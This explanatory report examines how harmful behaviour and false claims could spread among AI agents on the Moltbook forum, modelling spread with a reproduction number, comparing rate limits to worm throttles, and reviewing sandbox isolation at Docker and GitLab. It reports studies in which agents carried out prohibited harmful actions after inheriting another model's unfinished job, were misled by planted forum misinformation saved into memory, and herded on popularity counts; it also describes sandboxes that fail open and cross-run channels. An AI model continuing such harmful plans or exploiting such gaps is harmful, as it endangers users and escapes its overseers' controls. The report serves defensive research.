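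By the week before 25 February, the crypto share in m/general had fallen to 15.1%, which might mean the ban needed time to take effect. The share rebounded to 53.1% the following week, although the study lists no withdrawal of the ban.

All of these percentages depend on what counts as crypto. Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that 64.1% of all posts in m/general were token minting. That is higher than the crypto share in any week they compare, so they can't have counted the two the same way. *Agents in the Wild* makes the opposite error and counts too many posts as crypto. Its keyword search flagged 76,359 posts, but 44,094 of them contained "MOLT", which is also part of the site's name.

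### Verification puzzles

On 25 February, skill.md introduced a maths puzzle that agents had to solve before their posts became publicly visible. In the following week, posts rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam rose by 87%. The puzzle seems unlikely to have caused either increase. The same version of the file also relaxed its earlier advice to be very selective about following other agents, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

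Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the puzzles failed to reduce spam, but their data can be interpreted more favorably. Verified posts fell from 60.3% of the total to 27.6%, while posts awaiting verification rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. The number of verified posts rose only 19%, from about 7,300 a day to 8,700, while the number awaiting verification rose sixfold, from 3,500 a day to 21,100. If Moltbook actually hid the waiting posts until an agent solved the puzzle, most of the surge never reached the public feed. But the researchers' crawler could collect these posts, so other agents may have been able to read them too.

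The spam figure is inconclusive. It appears to cover hidden and visible posts together, and it relies on a label in Moltbook's own data, so a stricter spam detector would also have raised it. The week before the change already had some verification, since 10.9% of its posts had the status "failed". Either some other kind of verification existed by then, or the puzzles started earlier than the archived file suggests.

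### The redesigned heartbeat

Around 1 March, Moltbook replaced the eight steps of heartbeat.md with four. In the new version, Moltbook made replies to comments on an agent's own posts the top priority, told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, and added "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Posts fell by 48%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute directly to that last sentence.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the fall in posting to the redesigned heartbeat file. The comparison splits the data at 5 March, when the Wayback Machine first captured the new file. If the redesign happened on 1 March, four of the seven "before" days already had the new heartbeat. The "before" week also overlaps almost entirely with the week after the puzzles. If both windows are exactly seven days long, they differ by one day at each end, and their totals imply about 15,700 more posts on 4 March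 than on 25 February, so volume was still high several days after the supposed redesign. The later fall to 17,616 posts a day could be the end of the surge, and it still left volume 45% above its level before the puzzles.

The two other instructions had little effect. The share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that four days may be too short to see authors change how often they return to their threads. That may be so, but an agent on the default schedule reads the checklist 192 times in four days, and elsewhere they present overnight changes as typical of agents that follow instructions.

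### Rules in the checklist and advice outside it

The study's evidence for hard constraints consists mainly of the newcomer caps, the crypto ban and the redesigned heartbeat. But the ban and the heartbeat were written instructions to agents. A server can refuse a fourth post, but it can't easily judge whether an agent is posting "just because it's been a while". If that instruction did halve the number of posts, soft guidance worked very well. Moltbook may also have enforced the crypto ban with software, since Implexa's copy of the file includes an "allow_crypto" setting for new communities, but the study does not show that software enforced the ban in m/general.

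Zerhoudi and colleagues also distinguish between instructions in the checklist that agents execute at every heartbeat and advice in the other files. They think agents follow the checklist and ignore the rest. This is plausible because a language model responds to the text in its context, and an agent fetches the checklist, heartbeat.md, every half hour but may have read skill.md only once, at sign-up.

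The corrected crypto result fits this idea better than the original did. The ban was in skill.md, outside the checklist, and seems to have had very little effect. The redesigned heartbeat fits the idea badly, because replies and upvotes hardly changed even after they became explicit steps.

*The Moltbook Illusion* reports that only 2.46% of 226,938 posts matched the topics suggested in the sign-up file, such as something the agent had helped its human with that day, though some agents may have followed the advice in words that the search missed. The sample code in all 41 copies of the file used "general" as the community, which could help explain why most posts ended up there. Without the crypto spam, however, m/general's share drops to about 23%, so a large part of its dominance came from the minting agents.

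Experiments outside Moltbook are more informative than its live rule changes. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested how coding agents respond to revisions of their instruction files. Adding rules changed what the agents did, mostly when a rule named a command or file path that the old version had not mentioned. Unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect, and deleting a rule lowered compliance. The gains were smaller when agents loaded the file only on demand, which supports the idea that advice works less well when it isn't already in the model's context. Coding differs from posting on a forum, but these results make it hard to argue that agents ignore written guidance in general.

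Operators can also replace the platform's checklist. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, all with the same custom checklist. Some agents differed only in the file that described their personality. The one told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, and the one designed to explain things averaged 261. A personality description is very soft guidance, but it had a large effect here, although some of the difference could be chance because only one agent had each personality.

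The same experiment contains a small but direct example of a rate limit affecting how often agents ran. Wilson and colleagues woke each agent about 400 times in the week, or roughly every 25 minutes, to stay within Moltbook's limits. A before-and-after comparison of posts would not detect this effect, because the operators had adapted before their agents posted anything.

No published study seems to have repeated the six comparisons or directly disputed them, but better tests are possible with the Passau dataset and Ayan's, which are both public. The newcomer caps expire when an agent is 24 hours old. If the server enforced them, many agents should have stopped at exactly three posts on their first day, and activity should have jumped in the 25th hour. The crypto ban applied only to m/general, so other communities could serve as a control group and show whether the minting merely moved there.

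## Can the controls stop harmful behaviour from spreading between agents?

An agent that reads a false claim or a harmful instruction may act on it and pass it on, so one failure can cause others. Epidemiologists describe this kind of process with a reproduction number, *R*. Here it is the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects, and a simple estimate of it is:

R = c × p × D

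Whether a harmful behaviour spreads depends on *R* = *c* × *p* × *D*, where *c* is the number of exposures that one affected agent causes per day, *p* is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the behaviour, and *D* is the number of days until somebody corrects the affected agent. The behaviour can spread through the population if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1.

### A worked example

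Suppose an affected agent posts at each of its 48 daily heartbeats, each post reaches one other agent, 5% of those agents adopt the behaviour, and correction takes a day. (These numbers are invented.) Then R = 48 × 0.05 × 1 = 2.4. Each affected agent creates 2.4 new cases a day, while correction removes cases at a rate of one per affected agent per day, so the number of affected agents grows at a net rate of 1.4 per day. That gives the doubling time:

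doubling time = ln 2 / (cp − 1/D) = 0.69 / 1.4 ≈ 0.5 days, or about 12 hours

| Case | R | Number of affected agents | Total cases from one first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 48, p = 0.05, D = 1 day | 2.4 | Doubles every 12 hours | Grows until unaffected agents run short |
| c reduced to 6 | 0.3 | Halves every 24 hours | 1.4 |
| D reduced to 6 hours | 0.6 | Halves every 10 hours | 2.5 |
| p reduced to 0.02 | 0.96 | Halves every 17 days | 25 |

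The last column is the total number of cases, 1/(1 − *R*), counting the first case, the *R* cases it causes, the *R*² cases those cause, and so on. An *R* just below 1 is not very reassuring because this total is still large.

Rate limits act on *c* and moderation acts on *D*. The two can substitute for each other, but slow moderation quickly cancels the benefit of a rate limit. Moltbook may have needed up to a week to clear its February spam wave, and at *D* = 7, *R* is 2.1 even under the strict limit of *c* = 6.

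Isolation determines which agents an affected agent can reach. With the values in the first row of the table, one affected agent in a single population of 10,000 leads to about 4,400 within a week. If corrected agents can relapse, the share affected eventually settles at 58%. If the operator splits the same agents into 100 equal groups with no channel between groups, one case can affect at most 100 agents, although *R* inside the group is still 2.4.

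None of this prevents first cases. A thousand agents that each fail once in 10,000 heartbeats produce 4.8 failures a day without any contagion, and an *R* of 0.3 raises that to about 7. Even when *R* is 2.4, an outbreak that starts from a single case has a 42% chance (1/*R*) of dying out by luck in the standard version of this model, so seeing one incident die down gives an operator little evidence about how the next will go.

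The model's weakest assumption is probably that exposures are independent of each other. An average *p* of 0.05 could mean that each agent adopts the behaviour one time in twenty, or that one language model in twenty adopts it every time. In the second case, a forum where all the agents run on that language model would have an *R* of 48.

### One post, many readers

The example gave each post one reader. Forum posts have many, which makes a cap on posting much weaker than it looks.

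Suppose 10,000 agents each read 50 posts a day, for a total of 500,000 readings, and the feed shows every post equally often. If a typical agent writes 2 posts a day, there are 20,000 posts with 25 readers each. An affected agent that posts 48 times a day then causes 1,200 exposures, and with p = 0.05 and D = 1 its *R* is 60. A cap of 6 posts a day reduces *R* to 7.5, and a cap of 2 reduces it to 2.5. A cap of 1 doesn't reduce it further, because it also halves everyone else's posts. The 500,000 readings are then spread over half as many posts, so each post has 50 readers and *R* is still 2.5.

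So a cap on posting can stop an affected agent from posting more than the others, but it can't reduce *c* below the number of posts each agent reads in a day. To get *R* below 1 in this example, agents would have to read fewer than 20 posts a day. Forums rarely limit reading that strictly. Moltbook's limit on requests to its server presumably covers reading too, but it is far too high to matter here.

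Ranking in real feeds makes the problem worse, because a popular post may reach thousands of agents while most posts reach hardly any. A post also keeps exposing readers after its author has been corrected, so *D* must be measured until someone deletes the post. Deletion helps less if most readers see the post early, as the quick first comments on Moltbook suggest they do.

### What computer worms taught

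A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Each connection it makes reaches only one machine, so limiting connections limits exposures. Williamson (2002) proposed such a limit in *Throttling Viruses* after observing that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to those it contacted recently. His throttle therefore slows a machine's connections only to machines it hasn't contacted recently. Williamson later designed a similar limit for email.

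Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a working throttle that lets a machine connect freely to five recently contacted addresses. Connections to any other address wait in a queue, from which the throttle releases one address per second. If 100 requests are waiting, it blocks all new connections from that machine. The real worm Nimda, which attempted well over a hundred connections a second, filled the queue in a quarter of a second and got one connection out.

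The researchers then released the Nimda worm on a test network of 16 vulnerable machines, ten times for each share of machines fitted with throttles. Without throttles, it infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it down. With throttles on three quarters, it reached about half the machines in the first 20 minutes or so and had still not reached all of them after 70. When every machine had a throttle, it did not spread. This makes sense because a throttle stops a worm from leaving a machine but not from entering it, so the machines without throttles can infect all the others.

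Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) were less optimistic in *Internet Quarantine*, published the same year. They wrote that universal throttling could slow a worm up to tenfold but would leave its growth exponential. I think both papers can be right, because Moore and colleagues were discussing the 2002 proposal, which only delayed connections. The later implementation also blocked a machine completely once 100 requests were waiting. Delaying connections reduces *c*, whereas blocking the machine reduces *D*, in Nimda's case to a fraction of a second. With only the delay, *D* depends on how quickly people fix their machines. After the Code-Red worm of 2001, which infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours, most owners took 16 days to fix the underlying flaw. In the example above, cutting *c* tenfold to 4.8 with a *D* of 16 days gives an *R* of 3.8.

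The throttle also works only against fast worms. It allows one new contact per second, or 86,400 a day, so a language-model agent that writes to 48 strangers a day would never trigger it. A throttle for agents would need a far lower limit, which would obstruct agents whose job involves contacting many people.

### Speed and coverage

The main subject of *Internet Quarantine* was how quickly a defence has to react and how much of the network it has to cover. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code-Red among 360,000 vulnerable machines and called it contained if it infected at most 1% of them in 24 hours. They compared two responses:

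- Blocking each infected machine by its address worked if it took less than 20 minutes per machine.
- Filtering out the worm's code everywhere worked if it took less than 2 hours, because the first detection was enough to stop all later copies.

Defenders had less time to stop faster worms. To keep infections to 10% when a worm spread ten times as fast as Code-Red, they had to start blocking within 3 minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. When a worm spread a hundred times as fast, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes.

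These figures assume that the defence covers the whole internet. When filters were at the edge of only 75% of customer networks and took 2 hours to react, Code-Red still reached over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected networks kept it below 5%, because far more traffic passes through those networks. Filters at the 100 largest networks covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but a worm spreading at ten times Code-Red's speed still infected at least 18% of the machines through the remaining routes, however fast the filters reacted.

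Suspending accounts on an agent forum corresponds to blocking addresses on the internet, and deleting every copy of a harmful message corresponds to filtering by content. A forum's operator has an advantage over the internet's defenders because all posts pass through one server, but can't control what the same agents exchange elsewhere. Filtering is also harder on a forum, because an agent can pass on an idea in its own words. Moore and colleagues foresaw the equivalent problem for worms that change their code with each copy. In the extreme case, every copy needs its own filter, so filtering is no better than blocking machines one at a time.

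### Errors in teams of agents

Experiments on cooperating teams of language-model agents suggest that *p* can be very high, at least for errors that look like ordinary information.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six software frameworks for organising agents into teams. The first agent in each team received a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. The study then counted how many agents relied on the notice, excluding those that repeated it only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent relied on it, including in teams that had a reviewer or quality checker.

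Their model leads to a condition very similar to the one above. An error grows at first if

βρ(A) / δ > 1

where *β* is the chance that one agent's output makes another adopt the error, *ρ(A)* measures how densely the agents are connected, and *δ* is the share of affected agents that drop the error in each round of messages. So *β* corresponds to *p*, *ρ(A)* to *c* and 1/*δ* to *D*. For teams in which agents broadcast to each other, they estimated β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An affected agent would then keep the error for about 40 rounds, and the ratio would be about 15 even if *ρ(A)* were only 1. For teams organised around a central agent, the estimate of *δ* was zero. If no agent ever drops the error, limiting messages can only delay its spread, as with the worms.

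The condition is about growth and doesn't determine how far an error can travel. In a strict one-way chain, *ρ(A)* is zero, yet an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

In the two frameworks with a central agent, an error that started in that agent reached the whole team, while an error that started in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. This suggests that checking the few agents that all the others rely on would achieve more than putting an equal limit on every agent. On Moltbook, the equivalent of the central agent is heartbeat.md, which reaches agents directly instead of spreading from one to another.

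Forum agents might not be as gullible, because the planted notice was part of the first agent's own instructions and members of a team are supposed to rely on each other's work. The paper also offers only weak evidence for its claim that errors become harder to correct over time. Its measure is the amount of erroneous text that had accumulated before a correction, which rises from 1.0 to 3.9 rounds' worth when the correction comes later. This amount would rise even if late corrections worked perfectly.

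Xie and colleagues also built a filter that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictory claims back to the agent that wrote them and can check uncertain ones against outside evidence. They report that it prevented the error from reaching the final result in at least 89% of runs. This kind of filter reduces *p* rather than *c*, so it doesn't need to limit how often agents talk.

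### Inheriting an unsafe plan

Believing an outdated notice is a fairly innocent mistake. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at Tencent's Zhuque Lab asked whether agents also continue plainly prohibited actions. They propose that an agent may rarely think of a harmful shortcut on its own but readily follow one that another agent has already started. For a population of identical agents, their formula for *R* is c × p × D in different symbols.

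Their benchmark has 20 scenarios, in areas such as medical privacy, refunds and software releases. In each, the agent can inspect the situation, take one specific harmful action, or resolve the problem safely. Wu and colleagues ran every scenario in three ways:

1. The agent gets a legitimate task.
2. The agent gets an openly harmful request.
3. The agent gets the history of an unfinished job, in which another model has accepted the same harmful request and is about to carry it out. The only new instruction is "Continue".

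A protected log recorded whether the agent actually carried out the harmful action, so merely talking about it did not count. The main results cover four models:

| Model | Legitimate task | Harmful request | Inherited job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The increase from 0–5% to 40–95% combines the effect of a harmful goal with the effect of inheriting it. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, in which inheritance adds 5 to 45 percentage points. The inherited history could add little for Qwen, which already complied with 90% of the open requests without it.

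The samples are also tiny. Each percentage comes from 20 scenarios run once each, so the 5% is a single case. Wu and colleagues note that a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%. By their own test, the added effect of inheritance for Qwen and GLM-5.3-Flash could be due to chance.

A follow-up experiment shortened the inherited histories. DeepSeek caused harm in 85% of runs with the complete history, but in none when it received only the first 25%, 50% or 75%. It never resolved the problem safely in the shortened runs either, but ran out of time or left the job unfinished, so the lack of harm was not due to caution. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 6 of 60 shortened runs, and in all six the history ended at a fully written-out action. Agents may therefore be influenced more by an action that is ready to carry out than by a long argument for it, though the experiment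 did not properly separate the two.

I doubt that a forum agent would be this susceptible, because a stranger's post carries less weight than a record of work that the agent is told to continue. But even the low end of the range would be a serious problem for a rate limit. With p = 0.4, the strict limit of c = 6 that gave an *R* of 0.3 would give an *R* of 2.4 again.

Wu and colleagues say that they did not show a self-sustaining outbreak. Their benchmark covers one handover from a history they constructed, and they did not test whether the recipient would pass the behaviour on. They also found that some test environments let supposedly separate runs exchange data, but no agent in the study discovered or used such a path. They recommend closing unintended channels and training agents to resist inherited plans, but did not test how either measure affects spread.

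### Influence without messages

Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. In October 2026, researchers at Cornell and Stanford published *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which adapts a 2006 experiment called Music Lab. In the original, people downloaded unknown songs in several parallel online markets. In the markets that showed how often others had downloaded each song, the hits were bigger and differed more from market to market.

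The new version used 48 computer-generated songs, presented only as titles and lyrics, and 168,480 agents on 13 language models. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents decided without knowing what others had recommended, while another 16 groups of 720 agents took turns and saw a running count of recommendations. Eight of these groups saw the titles in random order, and the other eight saw the most recommended titles first.

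Seeing the counts changed every model's recommendations. When songs were listed in random order, the agents moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people had in Music Lab, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The shift was about four times as large as people's when popular songs came first. For all 13 models, with popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did.

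People's mistakes also tended to shrink over time. In 15 of the 16 human markets, choices in the second half were closer to the independent ranking than those in the first. The agents showed no consistent trend. Hashemi and colleagues note that the agents might still correct their mistakes in a longer experiment.

The comparison with people is rough because the human participants listened to the music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded songs instead of recommending them, and nobody has repeated the new design with people. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first. Hashemi and colleagues expect stronger models to be less susceptible on simple tasks like this one, but perhaps not on complex tasks or under social pressure. Because song recommendations are harmless, the study can't show that agents would copy dangerous actions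 as readily.

Still, the experiment exposes a gap in all three controls. A rate limit on each agent could not have helped, because each agent acted only once. A moderator would have found nothing to delete, because no single recommendation was wrong. The count did give the agents a shared channel, and hiding it removed the herding. Forums use vote counts to find good posts, so hiding them permanently would make good posts harder to find. A compromise might be to hide each post's count until enough agents have voted without seeing it.

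### Testing a rate limit directly

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a rate limit stops harmful behaviour from spreading among language-model agents. Wu and colleagues suggest comparing populations with safer training, with isolation, with both and with neither, but do not include a rate limit as a separate condition. The case for rate limits therefore relies on arithmetic and on a comparison with computer worms. That comparison is limited mainly because many agents can read one forum post, whereas each worm connection reaches one machine.

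A direct test looks feasible. Researchers could set up identical private forums, plant a harmless false claim like the one in *From Spark to Fire*, and give each forum a different cap on posting. Some forums should have a cap on reading instead, to check whether reading is what determines *c*. The researchers would need to log which agent read which post to tell contagion from agents making the same mistake independently. They would also need several forums for each cap, because the song experiment showed that identical populations can develop differently. Eight forums of 1,000 agents for each of three caps would take 24,000 agents, a seventh of the number in the song experiment, although each agent would have to act many times instead of once.

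## How are agents separated from each other and from production systems?

Splitting 10,000 agents into 100 groups limits an outbreak to 100 agents only if no channel connects the groups. Giving every agent its own sandbox does not guarantee this, because there are two boundaries to maintain: an outer one between the agents and the rest of the world, including production systems, and an inner one between each agent and the others. A company can have a strict outer boundary and hardly any inner one, so that a thousand agents can't touch the customer database but can still freely send each other messages.

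### The layers of a sandbox

Containers and virtual machines keep an agent's programs apart from the rest of the computer. A container has its own view of files and network but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel is not enough for the agent to escape. Docker, the company whose software made containers popular, offers sandboxes that run each agent in a small virtual machine, where the agent has administrator rights and can break anything. The sandbox does not protect the files, network access or accounts that the operator deliberately gives the agent, and an agent with none of these would be useless. The other layers of separation control that access.

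File permissions determine which folders an agent can read and change. In Docker's direct mode, the agent edits the programmer's real project files, while in clone mode it can read them but makes its changes in a private copy. Direct mode is risky even if the agent never leaves the project folder, because the agent can edit scripts that the programmer's tools run automatically outside the sandbox. According to InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026), several attacks on coding agents relied on trusted programs outside the sandbox in this way, without breaking the sandbox itself.

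An allowlist names the network destinations that an agent may contact and blocks all others. It stops the agent from sending data to an arbitrary server or fetching harmful code from one. But each approved service has its own connections, so the agent may be able to use those services to reach destinations that aren't on the list. InfoQ reports that GitLab drew this lesson from a breach at OpenAI. Allowlists can also be broader than they look. For example, a single wildcard in Docker's default list covers many Google services besides the AI ones.

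InfoQ recommends giving agents credentials (passwords and access keys) that expire quickly and work only for the task at hand. Docker keeps credentials out of the sandbox by having a program on the host computer add them to each outgoing request. The agent can't copy them, but it can still use them, for example to delete a customer's records. Short expiry times offer only limited protection, because an agent can make thousands of requests before a one-hour key expires.

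Test copies of data let an agent make mistakes without harming customers. But a copy that contains real personal data is as sensitive as the original, and a change that works on last month's copy may fail on the live system. A copy protects production only if the agent cannot reach the live system another way. Three incidents at Anthropic exposed weaknesses in this kind of separation, according to InfoQ.

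Human approval is the final check before a change goes live. In June 2026, GitLab, whose platform hosts software projects and runs agents on them, added a trial version of human approval for individual tools. Previously, according to GitLab's release notes, an agent approved for a project could use any of its tools without further review, including destructive ones. Administrators can now set each tool to run without approval, require it or stay blocked. By default, agents can read without asking but need approval to write or delete. This guards against damage more than leaks, since an agent can read a secret before it has to ask for approval.

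Approval also requires a person to be present. In unattended mode, GitLab's command-line agent runs every tool call without human approval, so GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* recommends using that mode only in a controlled sandbox.

Some of these layers are more dependable than others because of what enforces them. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* distinguishes limits enforced by the operating system from behavioural controls, which the agent's own software enforces. Behavioural controls may cover the agent's built-in tools but miss commands it runs directly. Written and enforced rate limits on Moltbook differ in much the same way.

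### Which agents can reach each other?

The inner boundary between agents is easiest to check as a graph. Each agent is a point, and an edge connects two agents if one can write something the other can read. For example, four agents, A, B, C and D, might each run in their own container with their own files and network. The company might then add a package cache, which stores software locally so that the agents don't have to download the same thing repeatedly.

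| What the agents share | Edges |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| A cache that only the company can fill | None |
| A cache that every agent can also write to | A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–D |
| A and B share a cache, B and C a results folder, C and D a test account | A–B, B–C, C–D |

The containers are equally separate in all four rows, but in the third row a shared cache connects every pair of agents, because the others can find anything A leaves there. Such a service connects n(n − 1)/2 pairs among *n* agents, which is 6 pairs for four agents and 499,500 for a thousand.

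In the last row, no service connects all four, but a message can still get from A to D if B and C pass it on. Checking that most pairs have no direct connection is therefore not enough. The size of the whole connected group limits how many agents an outbreak can eventually reach, and just 99 connections can join 100 groups of 100 agents into one population of 10,000. An outbreak would, however, spread less easily between those groups than within them.

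Edges can also run in one direction. Docker's sandboxes can't contact each other over the network, but they can share a folder of "skills", which are instructions and scripts that agents load for particular tasks. If one sandbox can write to the folder and 99 can only read it, there are 99 edges, all leading away from the writer. Read-only access does not protect the readers from what the writer put there, and Docker accordingly treats all sandboxes that share the folder as one trust boundary. (Its documentation gives the default access as read-only in one place and read-write in another, which is an unfortunate thing to be unclear about.)

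Agents can be connected without running at the same time, since a file from Monday's run can reach Tuesday's. Gaps in the outer boundary also connect agents. If a thousand otherwise isolated agents can all post to the same public website, the website connects them just as well as a shared folder would.

### Tencent's audit of public deployments

Companies rarely publish how they separate their internal test runs. Wu and colleagues at Tencent therefore audited 14 deployments across 15 public code repositories, which people use to test agents on tasks such as programming, web browsing and operating a phone. They highlighted six cases:

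| Deployment | Separation between runs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Separate containers on a common network; information passed between them | Test |
| Harbor | A separate network for each run; a direct read from another run failed | Test |
| Inspect | No network in the sandbox | Configuration files |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | Fresh data for each run | Test |
| WebArena, through BrowserGym and AgentLab | Shared web applications and accounts; a possible channel | Source code |
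| SWE-bench Pro, scoring stage | Shared workspace; one attempt could overwrite another's results | Test |

Both mini-SWE-agent and Harbor ran agents in Docker containers, but they set up their networks differently, so containers could communicate with each other in mini-SWE-agent but not in Harbor. Disabling the receiving container's network in mini-SWE-agent closed the channel, and programs inside the container kept working.

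In WebArena, agents have separate browsers but may share an account on the same web application, so one run could find what another saved there. Scheduling rules reduce this risk by preventing some tasks from running at the same time, but saved changes can remain after the run ends. The problem in SWE-bench Pro is overwritten results, which corrupt the scores even if no agent learns anything from another.

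The audit doesn't show how common open channels are, because its sample was small and the researchers ran only five local tests. In the mini-SWE-agent test, they supplied the other container's address themselves and no language model took part, so the test established that a channel existed but not that an agent would find it. Even so, the result shows that putting agents in separate containers doesn't prove they are isolated from each other. A benchmark's name doesn't prove it either, because people run the same benchmark on quite different infrastructure.

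### GitLab's sandbox, and jobs that run without it

GitLab's agent jobs run on machines called runners, which used to have unrestricted network access. According to GitLab's *Allow network configuration for Remote Execution Agent*, this was particularly risky for agents because outsiders can manipulate an agent through text it reads, and users can't approve each command an autonomous agent runs.

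The company now runs these jobs in a sandbox program made by Anthropic. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a job can by default contact only its own machine and host, the GitLab server and the service that coordinates the agents. It can write to its working directory and a folder for temporary files, but it can't read the keys that give access to other computers. Projects can add destinations unless an administrator forbids it. One setting, off by default, adds about 170 domains, mostly for downloading software. GitLab warns that agents could use those domains to leak data.

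These rules limit agents' access to outside systems fairly strictly but do less to separate agents from each other. Nobody can remove the GitLab server from the allowlist, because the agents' work is there, so two jobs with access to the same project can leave text for each other in its files. Anyone who can edit the project's configuration file can also influence jobs that other people start later, which run with those people's permissions. GitLab notes that the file can also include a setup step that runs outside the sandbox while the user's access token is present.

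The sandbox works only if the job's software image includes the sandbox program and the runner grants it enough privileges. If either is missing, the job by default logs a warning and runs without the file and network limits. The administrator's network rules don't apply either, so the job can reach everything the runner can.

Engineers call this failing open. A fire exit's electric lock should fail open, releasing during a power cut, while a bank vault should fail closed and stay locked. GitLab later added an option to make its sandbox fail closed, so that a job stops with an error if the sandbox can't start.

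Failing closed also makes faults easier to notice. Suppose 1% of 10,000 jobs use an image without the sandbox program. If the system fails closed, those 100 jobs stop and their owners report the problem. A system that fails open runs them unprotected, and the main sign of the fault is a warning in the logs of jobs that otherwise look successful.

The option checks whether a command with the right name is present, but a project with its own image or setup script controls what that command is. GitLab acknowledges that the requirement can't guarantee isolation for such projects. For jobs that might run without a sandbox, GitLab suggests a firewall on the runner's host, which doesn't have this weakness because it is outside the job.

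Agents that work outside these runner jobs, such as the one in a programmer's editor, need other protection. According to GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*, their security relies primarily on human approval unless administrators strictly limit the agents' tools.

### From forum posts to mail and code

A Moltbook agent may also be the assistant that handles its operator's mail or writes code for a company, so the same program can reach both the forum and production systems. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Running the agent in a container doesn't help much, because the operator has deliberately given the agent access to the mail and the code.

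OpenClaw ties the agent's forum reading especially closely to the operator's requests because, by default, it runs heartbeats in the same session as the operator's conversations. What the agent reads on the forum can still be in its context when the operator next asks for something, and the chat window doesn't show what the agent read.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, tested how far such content spreads. They built a private replica of Moltbook and had five OpenClaw agents read posts that recommended software versions with known security holes, risky financial products or scientific papers that did not exist. The posts contained misinformation but no hidden commands. After some unrelated tasks, a simulated operator either asked the agent to save its notes, with varying insistence, or made no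 such request. The agent then started a new session and got a task to which the false advice was relevant.

The results below are for agents without web search. In the "one post" columns, the heartbeat sent the agent straight to the false post. In the "1 in 20" columns, the agent browsed a community containing the false post and 19 harmless ones.

| Request to save notes | Saved, one post | Misled later, one post | Saved, 1 in 20 | Misled later, 1 in 20 |
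|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Explicit request to review the session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The columns for 1 post in 20 are closer to real browsing. Their percentages are consistent with 45 runs per row (five agents on nine scenarios), so 4.4% is only two runs, and the dip after "direct instruction" could easily be chance. Web search lowered the worst result from 75.6% to 42.2% with one post, and from 17.8% to 11.1% with 1 post in 20.

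The zeros in the first row mean that nothing carried over to a new session without a request to save. But OpenClaw can also be set to save notes automatically before it condenses a long conversation, so an operator who never asks isn't necessarily safe. Within the same session, false advice can influence an agent without being saved. In that setting, an agent with a "bold" personality followed the false advice in 61% of cases when a moderator had posted it and all the comments agreed, compared with 17% for a "skeptical" one. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's status, and on a forum where one operator can open many accounts, that operator could fake the agreement.

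For the spread model, 4.4–17.8% is a more realistic range for *p* than the results from cooperating teams, and it happens to include the 5% used in the worked example. However, these rates measure how often an agent misled its operator, not how often it repeated the claim to other agents.

All the agents ran on one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and on a version of OpenClaw from January 2026. A fix proposed in February would remove uneventful heartbeats from the session record but leave heartbeats and conversations in the same session. Zhang and colleagues suggest running heartbeats in a separate session and labelling each memory with its source, but they did not test either measure.

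### What isolation costs

GitLab's records show that its sandbox obstructed ordinary work in several cases. *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposed opening the standard folder for temporary files because language models tend to write there. The current rules allow those writes. Jobs also lost time trying to reach blocked outside tools, such as the task tracker Jira, according to *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode*.

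The largest of these problems came on 3 June 2026, when agent jobs in new and uncustomised projects could not start while the sandbox was on. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) traces the failure to a change in the default configuration, which needed a type of connection that the sandbox's network filter didn't support. GitLab reversed the change, and jobs were starting again by 17:25 UTC. The sandbox had started and was blocking a connection that the job needed, so failing open would not have prevented this outage. Outages like this give people a reason to turn the sandbox off, and they may leave it off.

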